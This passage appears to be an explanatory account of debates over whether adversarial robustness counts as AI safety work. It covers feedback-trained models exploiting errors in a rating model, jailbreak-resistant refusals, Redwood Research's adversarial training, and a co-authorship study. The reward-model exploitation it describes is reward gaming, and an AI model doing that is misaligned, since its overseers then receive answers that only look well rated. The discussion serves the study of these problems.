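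A more technical dispute was about learning from human feedback, where a model may learn to exploit errors in a second model that predicts people's ratings. One side argued that people would notice the resulting bad answers and rate them poorly, so poor robustness would only mean collecting more ratings. Companies already had a commercial reason to make that process efficient.

The defender of robustness replied that the number of extra ratings could be enormous. Suppose the second model has 20 weaknesses that can occur in any combination. Twenty corrections may be enough if it learns a general lesson from each, but people would need to make about a million (2²⁰) if they had to correct each combination separately. The sceptic answered that companies were already using the method successfully, and that training also penalises a model for straying too far from its starting point, which limits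 how much it can exploit the second model. The defender thought these safeguards helped but might not be enough for systems that surpass people. Even so, the defender considered robustness largely intractable and preferred systems that did not need it.

Other participants argued that robustness should count as safety work because of misuse. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its refusals would have to withstand deliberate attack. One advocate wanted safety courses and research agendas to include robustness, but suggested that it take up no more than 5% or 10% of the research by people focused on safety. A critic replied that companies could limit misuse in other ways when people use a model through the company's own service. Gleave later argued for layers of defence, a position close to the critic's, although *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) had still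 described models' vulnerability to jailbreaks as "far from a solved problem".

The question of who counted as a safety researcher arose after Redwood Research, a safety organisation, failed to make a text model fully reliable through adversarial training. A critic said a decade of broken defences had made the failure predictable, and asked whether researchers at Meta who did similar work without worrying about existential risk were also doing alignment research. A defender of the project answered that of course they were, but admitted being more enthusiastic about ordinary robustness research than was usual in the safety community.

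Roytburg and Miller's study of AI safety and AI ethics offers only an analogy for how two groups can stay apart, because it treats robustness as part of safety and does not measure the distance between them. Across 6,442 papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same category. Chains of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. Separate conferences, funders and departments can keep people apart even when their subjects overlap and nobody has turned anyone away. The division was still incomplete, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had a mixed record.

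Considerable evidence also points to a warmer reception. Open Philanthropy paid for Mądry's research at MIT as a contribution to AI safety, 80,000 Hours recommended work on adversarial examples to engineers who wanted to enter the field, and alignment researchers invited Carlini to warn them about the mistakes his own field had made. Forum comments show what some safety researchers thought, but they could have discouraged only the robustness researchers who read them. No robustness researcher whose reasons are on record mentions an unfriendly welcome.
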